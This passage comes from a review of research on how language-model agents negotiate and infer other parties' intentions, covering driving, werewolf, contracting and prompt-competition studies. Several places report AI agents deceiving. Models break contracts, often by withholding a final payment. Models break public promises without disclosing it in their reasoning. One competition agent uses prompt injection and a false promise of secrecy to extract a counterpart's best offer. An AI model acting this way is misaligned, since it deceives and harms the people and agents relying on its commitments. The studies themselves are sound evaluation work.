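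In the campsite dialogues, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly named the partner's top priority 79.2% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 29.2%. In job interviews with five issues, GPT-3.5 was right 19.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, and GPT-4 gave too few valid answers to score. The 79.2% isn't comparable with the 51.2% in *Mind or Message?*, because the campers negotiated over three goods instead of five issues and people wrote the messages.

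Some of the errors suggest that models had trouble keeping the two sides' preferences separate. In the campsite game, GPT-4 always identified its own lowest priority before the conversation began, but only 75% of the time after it had seen some of the dialogue. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the latest messages drew its attention away from its instructions. The partner's messages seem to have distorted the model's view of its own priorities, whereas in *Mind or Message?* the reader's own table distorted its view of the partner.

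Models also failed to use what they had read. In one dialogue, the partner says that he is good at making fires and can give up all the wood, but the models' replies don't use this information. Five expert raters rated GPT-4's replies in the hats-and-balls game about as coherent as people's (4.47 out of 5, compared with 4.50) but less strategic (4.04, compared with 4.39). The models tended to agree even to unfair offers. These are old models, but the sellers in the 2026 car study had the same weakness.

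### Working out what another driver will do

In both of those studies, models could often read the other side's preferences in the text. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) removed the dialogue. A model drives a car in a simple simulation and gets a written description of positions and speeds. In one of the three scenarios, another driver at an intersection intends either to drive through or to give way, and the model can infer which only from whether the other car brakes. In the other two, a pedestrian may or may not be about to cross, and a car may or may not make room for the model to merge.

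The right move depends on the hidden intention, so no fixed habit can succeed every time. Always stopping keeps the car from reaching its goal, and always going causes crashes. Kumar accepted a scenario only if a scripted expert that reacts to the other party's behaviour beat every fixed habit. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs in which the car reached its goal safely.

| Driver | Intersection | Pedestrian | Merge |
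|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Always proceed | 50 | 61 | 64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83 | 71 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 49 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 44 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 17 | 52 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58 | 58 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 62 | 39 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best average, at 68%. In the merge, no model did as well as a policy of always proceeding. DeepSeek-V3.2 was nearly perfect at the intersection but much worse than any other model with pedestrians, where it often stopped for someone who was only pretending to cross and then stayed stopped. Much of its success at the intersection may have come from caution, which a tester who used only that scenario might have mistaken for a good understanding of other drivers' intentions.

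Kumar also scored whether a model's moves suited the other driver's hidden intention, separately from whether it reached its goal. At the intersection, Mistral Small made suitable moves 92% of the time but succeeded only 58% of the time. This resembles the gap that Cosentino and colleagues found in car sales and Riemer and colleagues in rock, paper, scissors. Kumar's measure of understanding is less direct than theirs, though, because it scores moves, and a cautious model can make suitable moves without inferring the other driver's intention.

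In a harder version of the intersection, the other car brakes as if to give way and then drives on. Success fell from 90% to 40% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 90% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to 100%. Kumar attributes Gemini's result to waiting for a committed signal. This result is better evidence of attention to the other driver than a good result in the easy version, but a simple rule to wait until the other car has stopped would produce the same result.

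### Finding the werewolf

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, compared ten models across 4,588 episodes of 22 games. Three were OpenAI models, the strongest being GPT-5-mini, and seven were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. No model was best at everything, which fits Kumar's finding that the best model changes with the scenario.

Six of the games have hidden roles. In Werewolves, for example, villagers talk and vote to remove the werewolves among them. The votes give a fairly direct measure of social inference, because every vote is right or wrong and can be compared with random voting. As villagers, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their daytime votes for a werewolf, compared with 43% for random votes. The four smallest models did no better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B was right only 16% of the time. Nine of the ten models had no reliable advantage over random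 choice in at least one of the six games.

Models with higher ratings in the hidden-role games also tended to score higher on two written tests of theory of mind (rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.87). The ratings correlated almost as closely with scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning (0.81 and 0.76), so they may partly reflect general ability. Ratings in the economic games, which include bargaining, correlated much less with the theory-of-mind scores (−0.09 and 0.41). These weaker correlations are consistent with a model being able to bargain well without reasoning well about other minds, though there were only ten models and the economic ratings were less reliable than most.

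One of the bluffing games, Sheriff of Nottingham, shows how this can happen. Merchants may smuggle contraband past a sheriff, who decides whose bags to inspect and can take bribes. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, which came last overall, inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and ranked first in the game. It was worse than chance at finding werewolves, so it was probably following a habit that happened to suit this game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, which were the best at finding werewolves, inspected only 20% and 29% of those bags. They usually took the bribe, which paid them more on average than an inspection. But taking the bribe also left the smuggler about 5 gold further ahead, and the game ranks players by their gold.

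## What is lost when a deal can only be accepted or refused?

A candidate and an employer negotiating a job offer might agree on remote days this week and leave the salary until the budget arrives, or sign terms that either can reopen in six months. Most negotiation games instead end as soon as one side accepts the other's complete proposal, a rule called binary agreement. The objection to this rule is that it removes much of what a negotiator has to be good at.

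### What real agreements contain

| Part of an agreement | Example from the job offer | Can a game with a yes-or-no ending include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial or provisional deal | They settle the remote days now and the salary later | Only if play continues after a deal |
| Condition | The candidate gets a bonus for meeting a sales target | Yes, if the scoring can value it |
| Side deal | The employer promises the candidate's future team an extra hire in return for its support | Only if some of the parties can make deals of their own |
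| Deliberate vagueness | The job involves "reasonable" travel | Yes, but it is hard to score |
| Renegotiation | They reopen the salary after six months | Only if play continues after a deal |
| Keeping the promise | The employer still allows three remote days a year later | Only if play continues after a deal |

In 1985 Howard Raiffa proposed "post-settlement settlements", in which parties with a deal let a third party look for a better one, and keep the original unless they both prefer the new one. Suppose the candidate and the employer have settled on high salary without remote days, which gives them surpluses of 15 and 5 points. A mediator who knew both payoff tables could suggest low salary with remote days, which gives them 35 and 45, and both would switch. In most negotiation games the first deal is final, so the candidate and the employer would stay at 25% efficiency.

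Economists who study incomplete contracts, such as Oliver Hart, start from the fact that no contract can provide for everything, so it matters who decides when something unforeseen happens. Parties may also leave a term vague on purpose. Albert Choi and George Triantis (2009) studied clauses that let a buyer withdraw from a corporate acquisition after a "material adverse change", and argued that vague wording can benefit both sides even though it makes lawsuits more likely.

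### A bet on a sales target

A condition can create value when the parties disagree about the future, as in the licensing scenario in *PieArena*. Suppose the candidate and the employer are considering a low salary with three remote days, and the candidate suggests adding a bonus worth 10 points for meeting a sales target. The candidate sees an 80% chance of meeting the target, so they value the bonus at 8 points. The employer thinks the chance is 40% and expects to lose 4 points. Adding the bonus creates 4 points of joint surplus, but the employer won't agree to it without getting something in return. The candidate could offer to take a slightly lower salary.

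| | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Low salary, three remote days | 60 | 70 |
| Bonus, by each side's own estimate | +8 | −4 |
| Slightly lower salary | −6 | +6 |
| Total | 62 | 72 |

On these terms, each side expects to do better than under any original package the other would accept. The joint surplus is 84 points, 105% of the largest in the original list. A guaranteed payment of 10 points would not have increased the joint surplus, because one side would have gained what the other lost.

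David Lax and James Sebenius made this point in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), which treats differences in forecasts, patience and attitudes to risk as sources of joint gain. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie (1999) added that such a bet can expose a bluff. A candidate who privately put the chance at 40% would value the bonus at only 4 points and wouldn't give up 6 points of salary for it.

The extra 4 points exist only in the parties' expectations. If the candidate meets the target, the bet moves 4 points from the employer to the candidate. If not, it moves 6 points from the candidate to the employer. A tester has to decide whether to score what the parties expected or what happened.

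A fixed list of four packages can't express this deal, but a game with a yes-or-no ending can include it. The designer could add the bonus to the payoff tables, at 8 points for the candidate and −4 for the employer, and the parties could accept or refuse it along with the other terms. But then the agents wouldn't have to think of the condition themselves.

### Agents that could write their own conditions

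*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) lets agents negotiate the terms of a deal in ordinary language. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer negotiate 11 weeks of payments and deliveries. Ingredients may spoil, cost more than expected or arrive short, and only the caterer knows how likely these problems are. The contract can provide for a substitute dish, a smaller next payment, a later delivery or an end to the arrangement if there is a shortfall. A language model translates the contract into terms that a program can evaluate. The customer still has to accept the caterer's final text or walk away.

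Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. They included none of these contingency clauses in their contracts when they weren't prompted to, and 15.1% of the time they accepted deals that made them worse off. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that lowers its demands as the deadline approaches could find contracts there that benefited both sides.

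Agents added contingency clauses when the researchers encouraged them to, but the clauses hardly improved the contracts. Allowing conditions therefore did little to change how these models bargained. It did show that the models can fail to think of conditions or write them badly, a weakness that can't appear in a game that rules conditions out.

### After the deal

Sajja and Zimmermann also tested whether agents keep to a contract. The models were told to maximise their own payoff, and they carried out 180 prepared contracts with a programmed partner that complied as long as they did. The table compares the models with a program that also complies unless its partner breaks the contract first.

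| Agent | Payoff as customer | Turns in compliance as customer | Profit as supplier | Turns in compliance as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366.1 | 80.6% | 54.7 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 355.8 | 91.4% | 40.7 | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 347.1 | 93.0% | 53.9 | 82.7% |
| Compliant program | 343.8 | 99.4% | 49.0 | 99.4% |

When the agents play the customer, their ranking by payoff is the exact reverse of their ranking by compliance. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games as customer, usually by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable customer but the least reliable supplier. In one game it delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

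The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain this. Instructions had more effect. When the researchers told agents not to break a contract first, or gave them reasons to protect a continuing relationship, violations fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, though the agents' payoffs usually fell somewhat too. Testers should therefore be careful about treating the original rates as a fixed trait of each model.

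Older models also differ widely in how often they keep promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two players cross a board of coloured squares, paying for each move with a chip of the matching colour. On many boards at least one player needed the other's chips, and the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. When these promises weren't enforced, players failed to pay 32% of the time on average, in some cases because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 30B.

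With contracts that a program enforced, the players' average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with a contract written as code, and 46% with an ordinary-language contract interpreted by a language model. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-language contracts made agents overconfident that they had arranged enough, so they stopped making the further trades they needed.

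*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, mostly without mentioning the breach in their reasoning. As in Diplomacy, the promises weren't binding. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that agents have no means of carrying out. Renegotiation also raises the question of who can change a promise. In the simulated workplace of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept a promise even after the person it was owed to had released them from it, while larger or reasoning models dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they were released.

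### An agreement built from many small deals

Humanitarian negotiators and delegates to climate conferences often build agreements out of smaller commitments. Benac and colleagues worked with frontline negotiators on their March 2026 benchmark, which turns this process into a game. Most of the synthetic games have ten players and 15 goals, and every player knows what the others want. A turn works like this:

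1. The next player in the rotation chooses a partner.
2. It proposes up to two new commitments for each of them.
3. The partner accepts or refuses.
4. If the partner accepts, the commitments bind both players for the rest of the game.

The players receive their payoffs only at the end. Player *n* gets

*R*ₙ = Σ *G*ₙ(*g*) × *S*(*g*)

where the sum covers every goal *g*. *G*ₙ(*g*) is how much the player likes or dislikes the goal, and *S*(*g*), between 0 and 1, is how far the commitments have fulfilled it. Some goals count in proportion to progress, and others count only when complete. Two players can make a deal that helps or harms the other eight without asking them.

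The partner can still only accept or refuse each small deal, but the right choice now depends on what deals could follow. Suppose a proposal combines a goal worth 30 points to each player with one that gives the proposer 10 points and takes 25 from the partner. If this were the only possible deal, the partner should accept and gain 5 points. In the longer game it should refuse, because the proposer also wants the shared goal and will probably agree to it separately later. Benac and colleagues put traps like this into some of their games.

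GPT-5.2 converted position papers from a climate role-play exercise into games, but no language models played them. The main players were programs that used three methods to estimate the value of an unfinished agreement. The immediate method counts only the value that the commitments made so far would produce. The optimistic method assumes that every goal the player likes will be fulfilled anyway, so it judges a deal by the harm it might do. The pessimistic method assumes that other players will complete goals the player dislikes if they can do so without hurting themselves.

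The table shows how much each method changed the players' total payoff compared with no negotiation. The first four columns cover synthetic games in which the players' interests often clash.

| Method | Balanced goals | Mostly harmful goals | Mostly harmful goals, with traps | Mostly beneficial goals | Climate games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 14.5 | 5.7 | −12.8 | 46.9 | 18.9 |
| Optimistic | −14.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 | −260.5 | −82.7 |
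| Pessimistic | −34.1 | −185.8 | −196.6 | 53.7 | 26.6 |

No method did best everywhere. The optimistic method avoided the traps, but where most goals were beneficial, its caution left the players far worse off than if they hadn't negotiated. In the climate games, which had 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds, the pessimistic method's lead was small enough to be luck. In a separate set of balanced games, two programs that learned through play ended about 45 points below the score without negotiation.

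These results show that a series of binding deals requires judgments about the future that a single final deal doesn't. They can't show whether language models would make those judgments well, or whether the models that do best in ordinary negotiation games would also do best in a series of binding deals.

### Does a stricter protocol reveal ability or supply it?

Another way to study the rules is to change how agents communicate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) compared open chat with structured messages. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. One valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other did the reverse. Splitting both goods evenly would give them 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of its preferred good would give them 400.

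Two fairly small Llama models each played 30 games against copies of themselves in each of three versions. In open chat, agents could write anything. In the structured version, they used set message types for offers and acceptances. The third version added a program that checked each message and returned invalid ones for correction.

| Model | Version | Recorded deal rate | Efficiency in completed deals |
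|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open chat | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open chat | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the apparent gain in deal rate came from better record-keeping. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three open chats that their software had counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, an agent had stated the agreed split without writing "ACCEPT", and in the other, an agent had written "ACCEPT" on the wrong line. The true deal rate was therefore about 97%, whereas an earlier version of the software had recorded only 70%. The stricter format revealed agreements that the models could already reach, but it barely improved the terms. Even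 with structured messages, efficiency was close to the 75% that an even split would give.

In the third chat, an agent made a counteroffer and accepted it in the same message. If a checker returns such a message for correction, it catches a mistake that the model missed, so the score measures the model and the checker together.

Llama 4 Scout's results are harder to interpret. Its completed deals were less than one percentage point more efficient than Llama 3.1 8B's in open chat and almost eight points more efficient with structured messages. The format may have revealed a difference that chat had hidden, or Scout may have been better at using the format. Letting Scout practise with the format and then taking it away could help show which. If the gain disappeared, it probably depended partly on the format. Extra structure doesn't always help, though, as Cosentino and colleagues found when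 they made agents state a trade before every offer.

In a larger comparison, Liang and Xu took messages away from nine models that normally sent them alongside formal offers for a supply contract. Without the messages, the deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and efficiency from 95.4% to 92.8%. The weakest group of models lost 3.3 percentage points of efficiency, while the strongest lost 0.6. The strongest models may have lost so little because the contract had only a quantity and a payment to settle.

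Neither study tests the objection to binary agreement, because every version ended when one agent accepted the other's offer.

### The case for a clear ending

Many real choices end in yes or no. A job candidate signs the contract or doesn't, and a house buyer completes the purchase or withdraws. Even a complicated agreement with conditions and a review date usually needs a signature. Deciding when to sign is part of negotiating, and games where a deal can only be accepted or refused test that decision directly.

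A clear ending also prevents disputes over what the parties agreed to. In the games of Davidson and colleagues, two agents could both declare agreement while having different terms in mind.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents discuss how to share a pool of materials for their private projects, then separately submit orders without formally accepting a deal. If the orders add up to more than the pool holds, both get nothing. Pairs of agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds, even though the researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

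Some of those agents may have been greedy, since the rate was 24.7% where their goals conflicted most. But it was still 6.9% where both agents could get everything they wanted. The researchers found that agents sometimes lost track of what they had agreed. Many of these failures would not have happened if the agents had formally accepted each deal and a program had then placed the agreed orders.

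The same result also supports the objection. Making sure both sides understand a deal the same way is part of real negotiation, and models differ in how well they do it. When their goals were fully compatible, pairs of GPT-5 mini agents ordered too much in 3.8% of rounds, while pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents did so in 16.3%. If a program carried out every accepted deal, this difference would disappear from the scores.

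### What changing the ending might reveal

The strongest argument against limiting agents to accepting or refusing a deal is that it leaves out whether they keep their promises, and testing this could change how models rank. People who make deals need partners who will carry them out. In the catering game, the customer who earned the most was also the least reliable, so a person choosing an agent by its payoff could end up with one that routinely withholds the last payment.

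The objection is weaker for conditions, since a yes-or-no deal can contain them and the catering agents didn't use them unless prompted. For partial deals, the frontline-negotiator benchmark shows that the game requires different judgments, but it has no results for language models. There is even less evidence about renegotiation and deliberate vagueness.

None of these experiments tests the same models in the same negotiation with both endings. A direct comparison could use the job offer. In one version, a program would carry out the deal as soon as both sides accepted. In the other, the deal would run for a simulated year, during which the employer could cancel remote days and either side could ask to renegotiate the salary. If the models ranked the same and bargained in much the same way in both versions, the simpler ending would be good enough for comparing them as bargainers, but not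 for testing whether they keep their word.

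## What is lost when the payoffs are fixed in advance?

In the job example, the candidate's payoff table gives 40 points for the high salary and 60 for three remote days. Before anyone sends a message, the table has fixed which terms matter and how much salary the candidate should give up to work from home. It also scores each term separately, so the remote days are worth 60 points at either salary, although a candidate who could afford to live near the office might care less about them. Nothing in the conversation can change these numbers, even if the employer is rude or mentions that the rest of the team comes in every day.

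*PieArena* works in much the same way. Zhu and colleagues allow for deal-breakers, terms so bad that no concession elsewhere can make up for them, but these are also in the instructions from the start. An acceptable deal has to be better than walking away, not just as good, partly because a party with nothing to gain may prefer to protect its reputation. Reputation doesn't otherwise affect an agent's points.

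### A perfect score for the wrong deal

Suppose the table is wrong. The candidate told the agent that remote days mattered most, but really values the high salary at 80 points and the remote days at 20. The employer's points haven't changed, and each side still gets 25 points if they walk away.

| Deal | Candidate's points in the table | Candidate's real points | Employer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
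| Low salary, three remote days | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| High salary, no remote days | 40 | 80 | 30 |

An agent that bargains well according to the payoff table agrees to the low salary with remote days, and the tester records 100% efficiency. But the candidate gets 20 points from that deal, 5 fewer than the other job offer was worth. The only deal that both sides really prefer to walking away is the high salary without remote days, which scores only 25% on efficiency.

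The agent could have caught the mistake by asking the candidate which of the two deals they preferred. But an agent with a correct payoff table has no reason to ask, so tests that supply the table can't show which models would ask without it.

People can give an agent the wrong payoff table. They may never have considered how much pay they would give up for a day at home, or they may not like to admit that they mainly want the money. They may also be speaking for someone else. A recruiter negotiates for a company whose managers may disagree about what they need, and a candidate may have a family to consult.

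### Preferences that change during the talks

A payoff table that is accurate at the start can become inaccurate because people's preferences can change as they negotiate. Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004), in *Dynamic Valuation*, had people play a student and a financial aid officer who exchanged proposals for the terms of a loan. People came to like a proposal more after they had made or accepted it. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this, since people tend to bring their attitudes into line with what they have done. The officers also came to like proposals less when the student had made them, but the students didn't react this way to the officers' proposals.

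People also don't always act on the preferences they state before a negotiation. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* cites an analysis of thousands of negotiations on Inspire, an online system that asks users about their preferences before they start. In about 25% of cases, negotiators later acted inconsistently with the preferences they had stated. The paper also reports that when people with a finished deal could switch to one that was better by their own stated preferences, only 20.8% were willing to.

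These offers resemble the post-settlement settlements that Raiffa proposed, which both sides in the job example would accept at once. Some people who refused may have changed their minds during the talks. Others may have described their preferences badly at the start, or distrusted a proposal from a computer. An agent that represents a person has to handle all of these possibilities, but a game with a fixed payoff table doesn't test whether it can.

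### What people want besides good terms

In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked 103 people, including students, members of the public and professional negotiators, what had mattered to them in their own negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists sorted into four groups: feelings about the outcome, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship. The researchers call these feelings subjective value and developed a questionnaire to measure them, the Subjective Value Inventory.

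A payoff table scores only what the parties agree to. A candidate who gets a good salary but feels foolish about how they asked for it, or starts the job on bad terms with a new manager, has lost something the points don't measure.

People also rely on their feelings to judge how well they did. As Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu point out, a real negotiator almost never learns the best deal the other side would have accepted, so a sense of success is often the only feedback. That sense can be misleading, because people who aim higher tend to get better terms but be less satisfied with them.

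Subjective value can affect later payoffs too. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, studied people who negotiated in two rounds. Those who felt better about the first round got better individual and joint economic results in the second, even after accounting for their economic results in the first. Their feelings also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same person again, while their economic results did not. A test that ends after one deal and counts only points therefore leaves out subjective value, which can be worth money later.

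### A competition that scored feelings

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran a competition that scored subjective value alongside the usual points. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes the event and the paper that followed in *PNAS*. Entrants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so they differed only in their prompts. The organisers told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that it would rely on the entrant's advice.

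In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a second-hand table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Within each round, every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

The payoffs were as fixed as in other games. The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell the chair to the shop for $40, so they had $80 to divide. In the two contracts, each side could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if the talks failed. The organisers scored four things:

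- value claimed, meaning what the agent got for itself
- value created, meaning the two sides' combined points, in the contracts only
- the other agent's subjective value, from its answers to the Subjective Value Inventory
- the number of messages, where fewer was better

To compare bargaining styles, the organisers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (being forceful and pushing for one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. The ratings agreed fairly well with the ratings one of the researchers gave a sample of the prompts.

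Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises, while dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate. The effects on value claimed depend on whether the analysis includes failed talks. The table shows the average difference in an agent's own result for every 50 extra points of warmth or dominance, calculated from the published regressions.

| | Second-hand table | Chair | Employment contract | Rental contract |
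|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, all negotiations | +$6 | +$3 | +112 points | +226 points |
| Warmth, completed deals | −$6 | No clear effect | −33 points | −90 points |
| Dominance, all negotiations | No clear effect | +$3 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Dominance, completed deals | No clear effect | +$4 | +28 points | No clear effect |

Warm agents earned more because they reached more deals, though their terms were usually slightly worse than those colder agents got. An extra 50 points of warmth went with 338 more joint points per negotiation in the employment contract and 522 more in the rental contract, but among completed deals, joint points did not clearly differ with warmth. Nearly all the completed employment contracts were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, so an agent could raise its average mainly by reaching a deal. The main finding that warm agents did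 better holds for overall results, but a tester who looked only at completed deals would have concluded nearly the opposite.

The competition also can't show that warmth caused the extra deals, because the prompts differed in many other ways. One entry only told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible, and it scored zero for both warmth and dominance. Careless or joke entries like this could make cold agents look worse than they are. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. According to MIT Sloan, Curhan suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

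Many entrants seem to have drawn a different lesson from the first results. Among the 157 who entered both rounds, agents were less warm and more dominant on average in the second.

### Four of the agents

An agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions to win ruthlessly, and its prompt scored 100 for dominance and zero for warmth. In one negotiation, it refused $120 for the chair it was selling and called the offer laughable. The buyer went to the shop instead, which left the agent with the shop's $40. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it.

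The negotiation agent Therapist 2.0 scored high on both warmth and dominance. Its prompt was to build rapport above all, then use whatever it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at closing deals, claiming value, and creating value. It also did well on subjective value, which measures how the other side felt about the negotiation.

Inject+Voss relied on prompt injection, in which one agent gives another an instruction that the recipient should ignore but may follow. The agent asked its counterpart to list three offers, ending with its best, and falsely promised that it wouldn't see the answer. One buyer replied with $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss took the $120, which gave it the entire $80 surplus. The agent ranked second on value claimed but in the bottom 12% on the other side's subjective value.

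NegoMate won overall. Before replying, it worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. It ranked first on points in the contracts, second on the other side's subjective value and third on value created, so in this competition an agent could get a good result and still leave its counterpart satisfied.

### What a model's satisfaction means

In one published negotiation, Therapist 2.0 sold the chair for $126 and added a small cushion. The buyer, another GPT-4o mini agent, said the chair would be perfect for its living room and that it would be happy to accept, although it could have bought a similar chair from the shop for $120. A person might reasonably pay $6 extra for a cushion and a pleasant conversation. But the model had no living room, and the scoring gave the cushion no value, so the buyer lost $6 on the deal.

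When a model fills in the Subjective Value Inventory, it answers as a negotiator in its position might. Its answers could help predict how a person would feel, though they are not evidence that the model felt anything. The organisers tested this with transcripts of negotiations between people, and between people and AI agents. They had a model take the role of each human participant, read the transcript and fill in the questionnaire without seeing the person's answers. Over 228 comparisons, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with people's ratings, and so accounted for about a third of their variation. That is enough to compare large groups of negotiations, but not to tell whether a particular person was satisfied.

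The organisers also conclude that the patterns they found between agents would probably appear between people. The competition's ratings are a reason to doubt this, because they mostly reflect whether the agents reached a deal. In completed deals, agents rated their counterparts about 5.7 out of 7 in every exercise, with hardly any variation. An extra 50 points of warmth raised this rating by 0.02 at most. The overall averages of 4.4 to 5.1 imply that agents gave roughly 2.3 to 3.4 when talks failed.

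So warm agents got better ratings mainly by closing more deals, and the ratings added little information beyond the deal rate. Inject+Voss's low ratings may also reflect failed deals rather than other agents' objections to being tricked. If its trick failed, it was prompted to accept an offer only after hearing the same one five times, which may have caused many talks to collapse. People's ratings seem more informative, since in the two-round study they predicted later results that the first round's payoffs did not.

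### The case for fixed payoffs

The chair sale also supports fixing payoffs. We only know the buyer made a mistake because the organisers had set its alternative at $120. If they had relied on what the agent said about the deal, they would have counted it as a success. With a payoff table, anyone can check a result with simple arithmetic, and an agent can't raise its score by saying it is pleased with the deal.

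Fixed payoffs also make it easier to find out why an agent failed. TERMS-Bench could separate poor inference from poor use of information because it set the opponent's price limit. If a real candidate dislikes a deal, the agent may have bargained badly or misunderstood what the candidate wanted, or the candidate may have changed their mind.

Fixed payoffs also make comparisons fairer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* could compare people, language models and Bayesian programs under identical conditions because its game fixed each chip's value to each player. If the players had traded things they already had opinions about, one group might have gained more simply because its members' tastes differed more.

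Researchers also fix payoffs in advance when they study people. Since the 1970s, when Vernon Smith set out the theory of "induced value", experimental economists have known what each participant wants because they pay participants according to a table. Business schools teach with similar tables. Fixed payoffs can even help researchers study feelings. The finding in the title of *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* depends on equal outcomes, since otherwise people might have preferred whoever gave them the better deal.

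Some negotiators have something close to a payoff table. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan. A purchasing department can write down its price limits and preferred payment terms, so a game with fixed payoffs is a more realistic test of that work than of negotiating a job offer for someone who isn't sure what they want.

But someone who is paid by the point has a reason to want points, whereas for a model the payoff table is an instruction. The score therefore shows how well the model carries out a clear mandate. That is useful, but a person who hires an agent also needs it to understand the mandate correctly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed payoffs are a limitation of *PieArena* and suggest that later versions could use ambiguous payoffs and better ways of finding out what a party wants.

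The MIT competition can't show whether models would rank differently if they had to work out a person's preferences, because all its agents ran on the same model.

### Between a fixed table and a real person

One alternative to a fixed payoff table is to make the payoffs uncertain. Suppose the candidate's preferences depend on where the rest of the team works. If most of the team is remote, the original table applies, with 40 points for the high salary and 60 for remote days. If everyone else works in the office, the high salary is worth 80 points and remote days 20. The two cases are equally likely, and the employer will say which is true if the agent asks.

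An agent that doesn't ask does best by always getting the high salary, which is worth 40 or 80 points, or 60 on average. An agent that asks can get the remote days when the salary is worth 40 and the salary when it is worth 80, for an average of 70. The game now rewards an agent for learning something that changes what its own side wants, and a program can still score the game exactly. But luck affects every result. In half the games both agents get 80 points, so a tester has to run more games to see the difference between them or give both the same sequence of cases.

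A tester can also keep the payoff table but hide it from the agent. A program or another language model plays the candidate and answers the agent's questions, then the agent negotiates with the employer, and the tester scores the deal against the hidden table. If the same model also plays with the table visible, the difference between its two scores shows how much it lost by having to ask. This would catch an agent that never checked whether the candidate preferred salary or remote days. But a simulated candidate that knows its own values exactly is easier to interview than a person who has never thought about them. If a language model plays the candidate and contradicts itself, the tester may blame the agent.

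In Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, the preferences came from real people. A tester could interview each person, turn the answers into a table and score the agent's deals against it. But the Inspire results suggest that some people would then want something that didn't fit their own table. In *Dynamic Valuation*, having people rate proposals before the talks also affected how their preferences shifted and how often they agreed, so the interview itself may change the result. Repeating the interview afterwards would show whether a person's answers had changed, but not why. A tester also can't repeat the negotiation thousands of times with the same person.

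Asking people to choose between finished deals may be easier. Two agents could negotiate separately for the same job candidate, who would then see both sets of terms and say which they would sign, without knowing which agent had negotiated which. The candidate wouldn't have to put a number on any of the terms, and hiding the conversations would keep an agent's charm from affecting the choice. A tester would learn which deal the candidate preferred, but not by how much, or whether the employer would have agreed to something better than either.

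## What happens when agents bargain for real people?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, where Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings. Each of the 69 volunteers got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's instructions, in place of a payoff table.

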